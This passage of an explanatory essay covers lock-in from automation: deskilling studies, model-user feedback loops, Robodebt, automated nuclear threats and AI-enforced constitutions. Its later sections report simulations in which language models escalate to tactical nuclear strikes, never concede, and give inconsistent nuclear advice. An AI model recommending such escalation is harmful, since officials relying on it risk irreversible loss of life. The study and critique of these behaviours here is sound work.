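| Nobody else checks | 30.1 | 35 |

Each person does better by not checking, whatever the others do. So all hundred stop, each gets 35 instead of 40, and the quality of the reports drops from 90 to 25. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, as Hila classifies it. The popularity bonus completes the lock-in. Without it, about ten people would keep checking, since a checked report would still earn 30 points an hour, while unchecked reports would earn only 25 if everybody wrote them.

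The formula also divides quality by effort, so a careless report that takes one hour can count for nearly as much as an excellent one that takes three. A busy employee may see the matter that way, but a person whose benefit claim depends on the report cares only about its quality. The payoff doesn't include her loss.

Hila does not think that everyone must end up delegating. A minority of careful users may refuse to delegate, or institutions may introduce audits and rules on showing sources. In the example, an audit with an average penalty of 20 points for people who don't check would leave 56 of the hundred still not checking. A penalty of 5 would get the first person to check again, but keeping everyone checking would take a penalty of about 40, because the temptation to stop is greatest when all the others are careful.

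Hila assumes all of this without measuring any of it. The formula also contradicts the surrounding text. In the formula, quality falls from the first user onwards, but in the text it can rise at first and fall only after some threshold. The difference matters to a manager, because if there is a threshold, she could let thirty people delegate and be better off. Researchers have, however, tested one of the assumptions, that people who rely on software lose skill.

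### Whether skills fade

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had started using such software in late 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

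According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648). If the patients were alike in both periods, the doctors missed an adenoma in about 60 more people per thousand after the change. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

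But Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign doctors or periods at random, so a change in the kind of patient, the season or the doctors' circumstances could explain part of the fall. After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower, though the adjustment covers only what the researchers recorded. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

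A longer Norwegian trial, reported by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed the same 13 doctors over 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, which is quicker to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test. Among doctors with fewer than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. Among the more experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate in the last phase differed significantly from its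 rate in the first. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

The Norwegian result isn't a straightforward failure to replicate the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on some patients, whereas the Norwegians had given it up altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software has gone. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software, and so lost little skill by using it, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The experienced doctors' results are consistent with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds to a 12 per cent rise. Allowing for the different measure, that range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The results for beginners are less certain, because three of the seven performed 25 or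 fewer examinations in the last phase.

Two other studies had more encouraging results. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced the software and found no decline in their performance on unassisted examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter about that study, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues point out that most doctors improve with three years of practice anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with the software later did better colonoscopies, but their study included only six people.

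The evidence so far suggests that doctors may lose some skill while they use the software, but it shows no clear loss after the software is removed. If that holds up, a hospital that gave up the software might, at worst, perform less well for a while. The finding may not apply to office work. A doctor using detection software still handles the camera and looks at the screen, whereas a claims officer whose task is fully automated gets no practice, and none of these studies tested anyone in that position.

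### Models and users that confirm each other

Checking an automated decision requires an independent opinion as well as skill. If clerks base their view of a case on a model's output, and the model learns from the clerks' past decisions, their agreement with the model is very little evidence that the decision is right.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) puts this idea in mathematical form. It studies the lock-in of beliefs, in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and the alternatives fade away. A group of people and one language model estimate an unknown number, such as the share of benefit claims that contain a mistake. In every round, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and tells the model her current estimate and how sure she is of it. The model combines the estimates and reports the result. Each person treats that result as new evidence, although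 it is partly based on what she told the model earlier. She therefore counts her own evidence twice and passes her inflated confidence back to the model.

How far this goes depends on one product:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the model gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the model's. Each trip from the people to the model and back multiplies old confidence by the product of these three numbers. If the product is 0.9, old confidence shrinks with each trip, and new measurements gradually correct early mistakes. If the product is 1.1, old confidence is 2.6 times as large after ten trips and 117 times as large after fifty, so the first few measurements outweigh almost everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth when the product is 1 or less and is certain to miss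 it when the product is higher.

With 100 people, two weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Suppose an office has 50 clerks, the model gives each clerk a weight of 0.05, and each clerk gives the model a weight of 0.3. Multiplying the number of clerks by the two weights gives 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1, so the office is safe. If a good year persuades the clerks to raise their weight to 0.5, the product becomes 1.25, and growing trust alone takes the office over the threshold without any change to the software.

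As with Pierson's urn, early accidents decide where the group ends up. In the theorem, however, missing the truth means only settling on something other than the exact value, so the group's error could be trivial. The theorem also rests on the assumption that nobody ever notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking works against lock-in, as do abilities that models acquire from sources other than people.

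The researchers also simulated 100 people with views on contentious questions from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played all the people and an authority they consulted in each round. The people took the authority for an expert, but it only summarised their own opinions. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the scale, even when its views started out balanced. This shows that the mechanism can work in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about human beings because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts during the simulation.

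To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing mainly on morality, politics and religion. If a feedback loop exists, variety should decline over time, and decline faster once a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one.

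The first prediction held for GPT-4, but among GPT-3.5 users the main measure of variety rose. The second prediction had more support, since the trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which data were available, although some alternative measures did not show this. A further test followed the heaviest users individually. All six versions of it pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two gave statistically significant results, and neither of those used the main measure.

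Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised experiments. Variety is also a loose proxy for what the theory is about. People may ask a chatbot a narrower range of questions because they have learned what it does well, while their opinions stay the same.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government department used an automated process, known as Robodebt, to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid. The department removed human checks because the savings depended on doing so. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

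By law, a person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals employers reported for longer periods, often a whole year. The software divided each total evenly among the fortnights. Where this average exceeded the amount a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the software calculated that the government had overpaid her.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, in which she correctly reports no income. The software spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned $1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $100 (an invented rate), she appears to owe $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850, when she actually owes nothing. The scheme could also add a penalty of 10 per cent.

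The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for closer inspection. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do this work themselves and disprove the debt. They had to explain discrepancies that might be five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

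Anyone who didn't reply got a debt based on the average, even if the letter had gone to an old address. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Some people who did respond logged in and confirmed that the annual figure was right, but nothing warned them that the software would then average it. By late January 2017 the online system had produced debts based on averaging for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

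The department had taken on too many reviews to go back to the old procedure. It planned 866,857 for the first three financial years alone, which would have taken compliance officers 43 years at their previous rate. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week, the same as the number of files its staff used to review in a year. When people couldn't make the website work, the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer them, which reduced the savings.

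Warnings began before the scheme did. In 2014 an assistant director in the department had reservations about the lack of testing, as Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, recounts. The main legal and public warnings, and the responses to them, were these (Human Services ran the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for policy and law):

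| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 left out averaging and said no new law was necessary |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Welfare groups and the press reported false debts | Ministers defended the scheme, and Human Services paused the online system for improvements |
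| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated whether averaging was legal | Officials gave him a misleading account, he cleared the system in April, and it resumed |
| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected the individual cases and kept the rule |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the draft completed or acted on it |
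| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt in a court case | Human Services reduced that debt to nothing, hoping to end the case, and sought further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not support a debt | The government stopped relying on it alone on 19 November |

The government acted about five years after the first legal warning and nearly three years after newspapers had widely reported the false debts.

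The change announced in November 2019 applied only from then on, and existing debts stood. Six months later the government promised refunds. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The New Daily (2023) valued a 2020 settlement with victims at A$1.2 billion, but this figure may overlap with the refunds, so adding the two could count some money twice.

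A refund that arrives years late does not undo what people went through while the money was missing. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Others spent weeks searching for old payslips, dealt with debt collectors or came to feel like criminals. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that mothers told the commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

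Human Services switched the online system off in January 2017 and people then chose to restart it, so an inability to switch off the software does not explain these events. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated, and referred nobody for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

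Financial and political pressures kept the scheme going. The budget package that contained it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and ministers had defended it in public. Each further month of unlawful debts also made an admission more expensive, because the government would eventually have to repay more. This is the kind of self-reinforcing process Pierson describes, and it would have worked in much the same way, though far more slowly, if clerks had done the averaging by hand.

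Robodebt's software calculated debts, whereas the software in the Dutch childcare benefits affair mainly helped tax officials choose whom to examine. It scored applications for risk, partly by nationality. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often demanded a whole year's allowance back over a small mistake. Officials themselves applied this all-or-nothing rule, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In both countries, officials heard complaints for years but kept the system running.

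### When automation makes a rule easier to change

The end of Robodebt also supports the view that automated rules can be easier to change than human habits. One announcement ended the sole reliance on averaging for everybody. If hundreds of clerks had applied the rule from memory, the department would have had to retrain each of them and then check that nobody had gone back to the old rule. The packaging company has the same advantage on a smaller scale. When its manager lowers the maximum price from $1.20 to $1.10, the agent's next order follows the new limit, whereas a human buyer might go on paying $1.15 to a supplier she likes.

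Uniform rules can also make past errors easier to find. If software applied the same faulty formula to everyone and kept a record of doing so, the agency can list the people affected, whereas a clerk's misreading of the law is hidden in whichever files she handled. The Australian government could promise refunds to everyone whose debts rested wholly or partly on averaging, without first deciding each case on its merits.

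The drawback is that a bad rule takes effect as fast as a good one. At Robodebt's rate, two weeks of automated notices equalled two years of manual reviews. An agency that needs two years to retrain its clerks may therefore do less damage than one that can update its software overnight but takes a month to notice a fault. How quickly people notice depends on whether anyone still checks the decisions and would recognise a wrong one.

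An organisation can also depend on an automated system even when the rule it applies is easy to change. Human Services could have dropped averaging in a day, but it could never have carried out 866,857 reviews by hand. Changing a rule takes longer as more systems come to rely on its output. For example, if the packaging agent starts to favour a distant supplier, the warehouse has to reschedule its lorries.

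Automation's advantage here is that one successful complaint can lead an agency to correct every similar case, if people have the right to contest decisions and the agency looks for the general fault behind each complaint. Each tribunal ruling identified an error in the formula, but Human Services treated it as an error in one person's file.

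## Military decisions that cannot be called back

The Australian government could refund money it had collected unlawfully, even if years late, but a military decision may kill people, which no later remedy can undo. Automation can make a military decision irreversible in three ways. It can shorten the process leading to a strike that nobody can stop once it has started. It can keep an exchange of fire going past the point where a person could have intervened. It can also leave a force unable to fight without software, so that nobody dares to switch the software off.

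### Missiles, fast exchanges and dependent forces

A bomber crew can turn back on a radio order, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile in flight, so every check has to come before the launch. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated that an American strike was on its way. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recount in *Out of the Loop* that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, attributed the warning to a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. If he had, the Soviet leaders might have retaliated immediately.

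The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Once activated, Perimeter monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person. That person would have been in a worse position than Petrov, because he could not have consulted his superiors and much of what he knew would presumably have come from the system he was supposed to check.

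An exchange between automated systems can move too fast for human review even if each step is small. Suppose two countries' air-defence programs respond to each other along a border, making one move every 20 seconds, and an officer needs three minutes to understand what is happening. By then the programs have made nine moves, and the officer faces a situation that no one chose. In the nearest well-known case, the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. Share prices recovered, but no one could expect a similar recovery after nine rounds of missile fire.

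An army can also become dependent on software more gradually. Suppose officers in an air-defence headquarters can assign guns to 50 incoming drones an hour by hand. Their army buys software that can handle 1,000 an hour, and the enemy responds by sending 600. The army can still switch the software off, but eleven out of twelve drones would then get through. Keeping the officers in practice doesn't prevent this, because the enemy has adapted to the software. If the officers also lose their skills, as some doctors may when they use detection software, even more drones would get through.

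American legislators have started to treat dependence on AI as a risk. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement in the armed forces and to protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads. Congress has not passed either bill.

### Automated nuclear threats

Schelling's logic of commitment implies that a nuclear threat should be more convincing if a computer will carry it out automatically, even when a leader could see that this would be suicidal.

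Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether the people being threatened see it that way. They ran three experiments in Britain, two with members of the public and one with members of Parliament, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the opening version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces or send strike aircraft against them, but does not mention nuclear weapons. In a later version, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO does either. Some participants read that Putin would decide whether to launch, and others that Russia's AI would launch as soon as its early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. In the AI scenario, British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

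Mentioning nuclear weapons made a clear difference. In the first public study, the share of people who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The effect of automating the threat was less consistent:

| Automated threat compared with one that Putin controls | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
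|---|---|---|---|
| Did people think Russia more likely to carry it out? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Were people less willing to defy it? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did people think an accidental launch more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

The wording explains part of this. In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the other two studies because a real system might well include an override.

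Puzzlingly, automation made the MPs less willing to defy the threat, even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The difference could also be due to chance. It was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, and with 117 people a gap that large would appear about one time in 25 if automation had no effect.

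The public's answers also raise a problem for the theory. A threat gives people a reason to comply only if defiance is more dangerous than compliance. Suppose someone puts the chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon at 50 per cent if NATO acts and at 20 per cent, by accident, if NATO holds back. Defiance adds 30 points of risk. If automation raises the first figure by 12 points and the second by 13, defiance adds 29, so the reason to comply is no stronger. Yet in the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat Putin controlled. Respondents may have been reacting to the total danger, or have assumed that Russia would turn the system off once NATO backed down.

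These results could still tempt a government to give up control. A leader who believes the other side is close to yielding may think a few extra points of credibility will be enough to make it yield. Some people already recommend automation for defensive reasons. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own Dead Hand because new weapons leave so little time to respond to a first strike. But the experiments measured only how targets react, not whether leaders would adopt such a system. A real opponent might also doubt that the system was on, just as a supplier may doubt a company's claim that its agent never yields.

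The threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with the vague warning, both explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and favour nuclear disarmament less. Automation added little to these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a rival's extra military spending takes years to have an effect, while a successful threat brings immediate benefits. A leader who mainly cares about the current crisis may therefore ignore the rival's buildup, leaving her successors to face a better-armed opponent.

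### Language models in a simulated crisis

The people in those experiments became more cautious when they read a nuclear threat, but language models in a simulation by the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne mostly did not. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

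In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one they had announced. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. Above a certain level, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the list. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

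No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating choice they made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of actions. When models de-escalated, they did so by using less violence. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets, appeared in 95 per cent of games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

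Deadlines coincided with a sharp change in behaviour. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with one, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak escalation rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to threatening the enemy's cities. Claude's record fell from six wins in six matches without a deadline to two in six with one.

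GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because of the accident rule. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other it had chosen several tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. (A few of Payne's footnotes describe these outcomes as choices of full nuclear war, but his main text attributes both to accidents.) Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

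The accident rule is useful for thinking about irreversibility, even though its probabilities are invented. A final warning is one step below full war, so any accident would lead to full war. The tactical strikes were three steps below, so only the largest accident could do so. If the chance of an accident is 10 per cent and its three sizes are equally likely, the final warning carries a 10 per cent risk of full war and the tactical strikes about 3 per cent. Repeating the final warning for five turns would raise the risk to 41 per cent. A leader who plans to stop just short of full war is therefore relying on no accident happening while she stays there.

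Several features of the game encouraged escalation. A side that conceded while its opponent stood firm lost territory, and the scoring gave it no credit for avoiding a war. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose full nuclear war in the same turn. In the scenarios, the models were also warned that backing down would make allies defect or invite challenges around the world. In one, they were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. That scenario and another, in which defeat meant the end of the regime, both had deadlines, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the higher stakes as well as the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects, but notes that each model behaved consistently across different scenarios.

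The nuclear policy specialists Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to treating such simulations as wargames. They argue that wargames are meant to study how people make judgements under pressure, and that a game between language models only produces data about language models. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because models learn from published strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and the doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

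Their first objection works well against using the simulation to predict what human leaders would do. It is weaker when the concern is an officer who asks a model for advice, because the simulation provides the data about the model that she needs. The training-data explanation is plausible, but neither Panda and Reddie nor Payne tested it. It also has to account for GPT-5.2's restraint when there was no deadline, which Payne tentatively attributes to later training on human feedback.

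Another experiment suggests that results depend heavily on the set-up. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country whose defenceless opponent could not retaliate, in a game where launching always won. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of runs in every condition. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in no Japanese runs.

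### Advice that changes when the question is repeated

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from August 2026, tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, with no contest to win. Half of the scenarios were about escalation in a crisis. Different versions changed which country was making the decision, and some added sentences that raised the stakes. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses in all. In the crisis scenarios, the models had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

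In this study the models were far more restrained than in Payne's games. They recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of responses. Recommendations to either use or threaten to use them ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of cases. The two studies used mostly different models, and declining to escalate is not the same as making a concession. But both included GPT-5.2, and the contrast suggests that some of the escalation in Payne's games came from the rules.

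The benchmark's most useful finding for anyone who might rely on such advice is that the advice often changed between runs. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options every time, but the order had little influence in the crisis scenarios.

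Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. A staff officer who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of getting that answer, and she could not tell from it that the model usually recommends something else. If she asks five times, she has about a two in three chance of seeing the answers disagree. Repeating the question takes little effort, but somebody has to think of it and the crisis has to leave time for it. Even so, consistency does not make the advice good. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in these scenarios and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

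The rate of nuclear recommendations also varied by country. Averaged over all models, it was 31 per cent when the decision-maker was North Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap bias, because some of it may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and had no clear effect on most of the others.

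The fixed list of options limits what these figures mean. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the crisis prompts, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, though many of their alternatives were close to something already on the list. There is also no human comparison, so nobody knows whether five experts would agree more often than five runs of one model. Developers have replaced most of the models in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date, but it is probably still necessary to ask a model more than once.

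### Whether better warning gives leaders more time

Automation might also make hasty decisions less likely. Suppose a leader has twelve minutes to respond after the first sign of an attack, and analysts need eight of them to study the radar and satellite data. If software can do the same work in two minutes, she has ten minutes to think instead of four. Schwartz and Horowitz list this extra time as a possible stabilising effect of AI. They also report the argument that software may raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer real attacks because it can process far more data than people can in a short time.

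Even Perimeter can be defended on these grounds. Leaders who are confident that their country will retaliate even if they die have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, and can wait for the first explosion to confirm that the attack is real. This benefit disappears if they use the system to make threats, as Putin does in the experiments, because the system then launches as soon as the warning arrives.

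The benefit of better warning depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose a system wrongly reports an attack once in a thousand days, never misses a real one, and the chance of a real attack is one in a million each day. It will raise about four false alarms in ten years, and 999 out of every 1,000 alarms will be false. Software that made false alarms ten times rarer would probably raise none in that time, but 99 out of every 100 alarms would still be false.

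The officer on duty might find that hard to believe, because she may never have seen the system make a mistake and people tend to question reliable software less. Better warning systems would then produce fewer false alarms like the one Petrov faced, but each would be more dangerous. Developers also have no data from real nuclear attacks to train the software on, and the data they have can mislead. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators mostly gave it information that fitted their suspicions, and its biased assessments contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

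The case for automated warning is good if governments use the time it saves to deliberate rather than to launch sooner, and if they keep officers who are willing to doubt its warnings.

### What governments have promised

Governments have made several promises to keep people in control, but have mostly said little about what those people must be able to do. American policy on autonomous weapons rests on Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise an appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force. It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though many new ones need approval from senior officials. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, has since announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd.

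In practice, the directive's standard depends heavily on staffing. If software proposes 120 targets an hour to one officer, she has 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the headquarters needs ten officers to check them all, or must accept 12 targets an hour. A commander under fire will want neither, so "appropriate" could easily come to mean whatever the pace of the fighting allows.

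At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a written statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having made some commitment of this kind.

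The automatic launch system in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments would break this promise. Perimeter would arguably keep it, since a person in a bunker made the final decision. A president would arguably keep it too if she approved a launch because a screen showed a 98 per cent chance of an attack and two minutes to respond. At a minimum, no signal should be able to travel from a warning computer to a missile without a human act. For that act to be a real decision, the person also needs three things that the 2024 statement doesn't mention: the authority to refuse, some information that doesn't come from the same computer, and time to consider it.

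President Trump's talks with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 seemed to go further, because they covered conventional forces as well. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement as ruling out any "major military operation" launched without human involvement. That is a much narrower promise, because it would allow a general to order an attack and then leave software to choose every target for the next twelve hours.

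VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed off on a written declaration the same day, but the subjects Croucher (2026) lists in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* are United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war.

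An unwritten agreement can still matter if both sides act on it. To do so, they would have to decide which operations count as major and what a person must do to count as involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Each government also has a reason to interpret it loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

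It would be difficult for outsiders to check whether a weapon waits for approval, because one that does can look just like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Governments could more easily show each other how they train and staff their headquarters, for instance by holding exercises with the software turned off. They have also begun to prepare for mistakes. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Mint's *US, China set up AI dialogue; operationalise boards of trade, investment*. In a fast exchange, the channel would help only if an officer on each side could find out within minutes what her own software had done and had the authority to stop it.

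## Institutions and treaties enforced by AI

The agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen will last only as long as their successors, generals and programmers choose to honour it. Every political settlement so far has had this weakness, because the people who must carry it out change their minds, retire and die. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could remove the weakness by enforcing a constitution or treaty itself, so that the settlement could last far longer than any earlier one.

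*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed version of this argument. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. A feature of the world is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards. Suppose ten forms of world government each have a 10 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run. If a war raises one of them to 91 per cent and cuts the others to 1 per cent each, the war has locked in the form of government, even if that government takes another century to appear.

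Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in leaves out whether anyone could still change course. The philosopher Toby Ord's stricter definition requires change to be almost impossible. By that standard, a ruler who could repeal a law but never will has not locked it in, although such rulers are an obvious worry. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition has the drawback of treating a dictator's rash decree the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

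### How an AI could enforce a constitution

The philosopher William MacAskill summarizes the mechanism in a few steps in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He starts with a single dominant country, company or alliance that wants to fix a constitution indefinitely.

The dominant power must first specify the constitution in a form that covers cases nobody has thought of. A written text can't do this, so the dominant power also trains an AI that understands the text and can rule on new cases. MacAskill compares consulting this AI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, who helped create the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

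The AI must also aim to enforce the constitution. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than aligning AI in general, because human-level ability would be enough and the AI's values would only have to be close to its makers'. A dominant power could also ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check.

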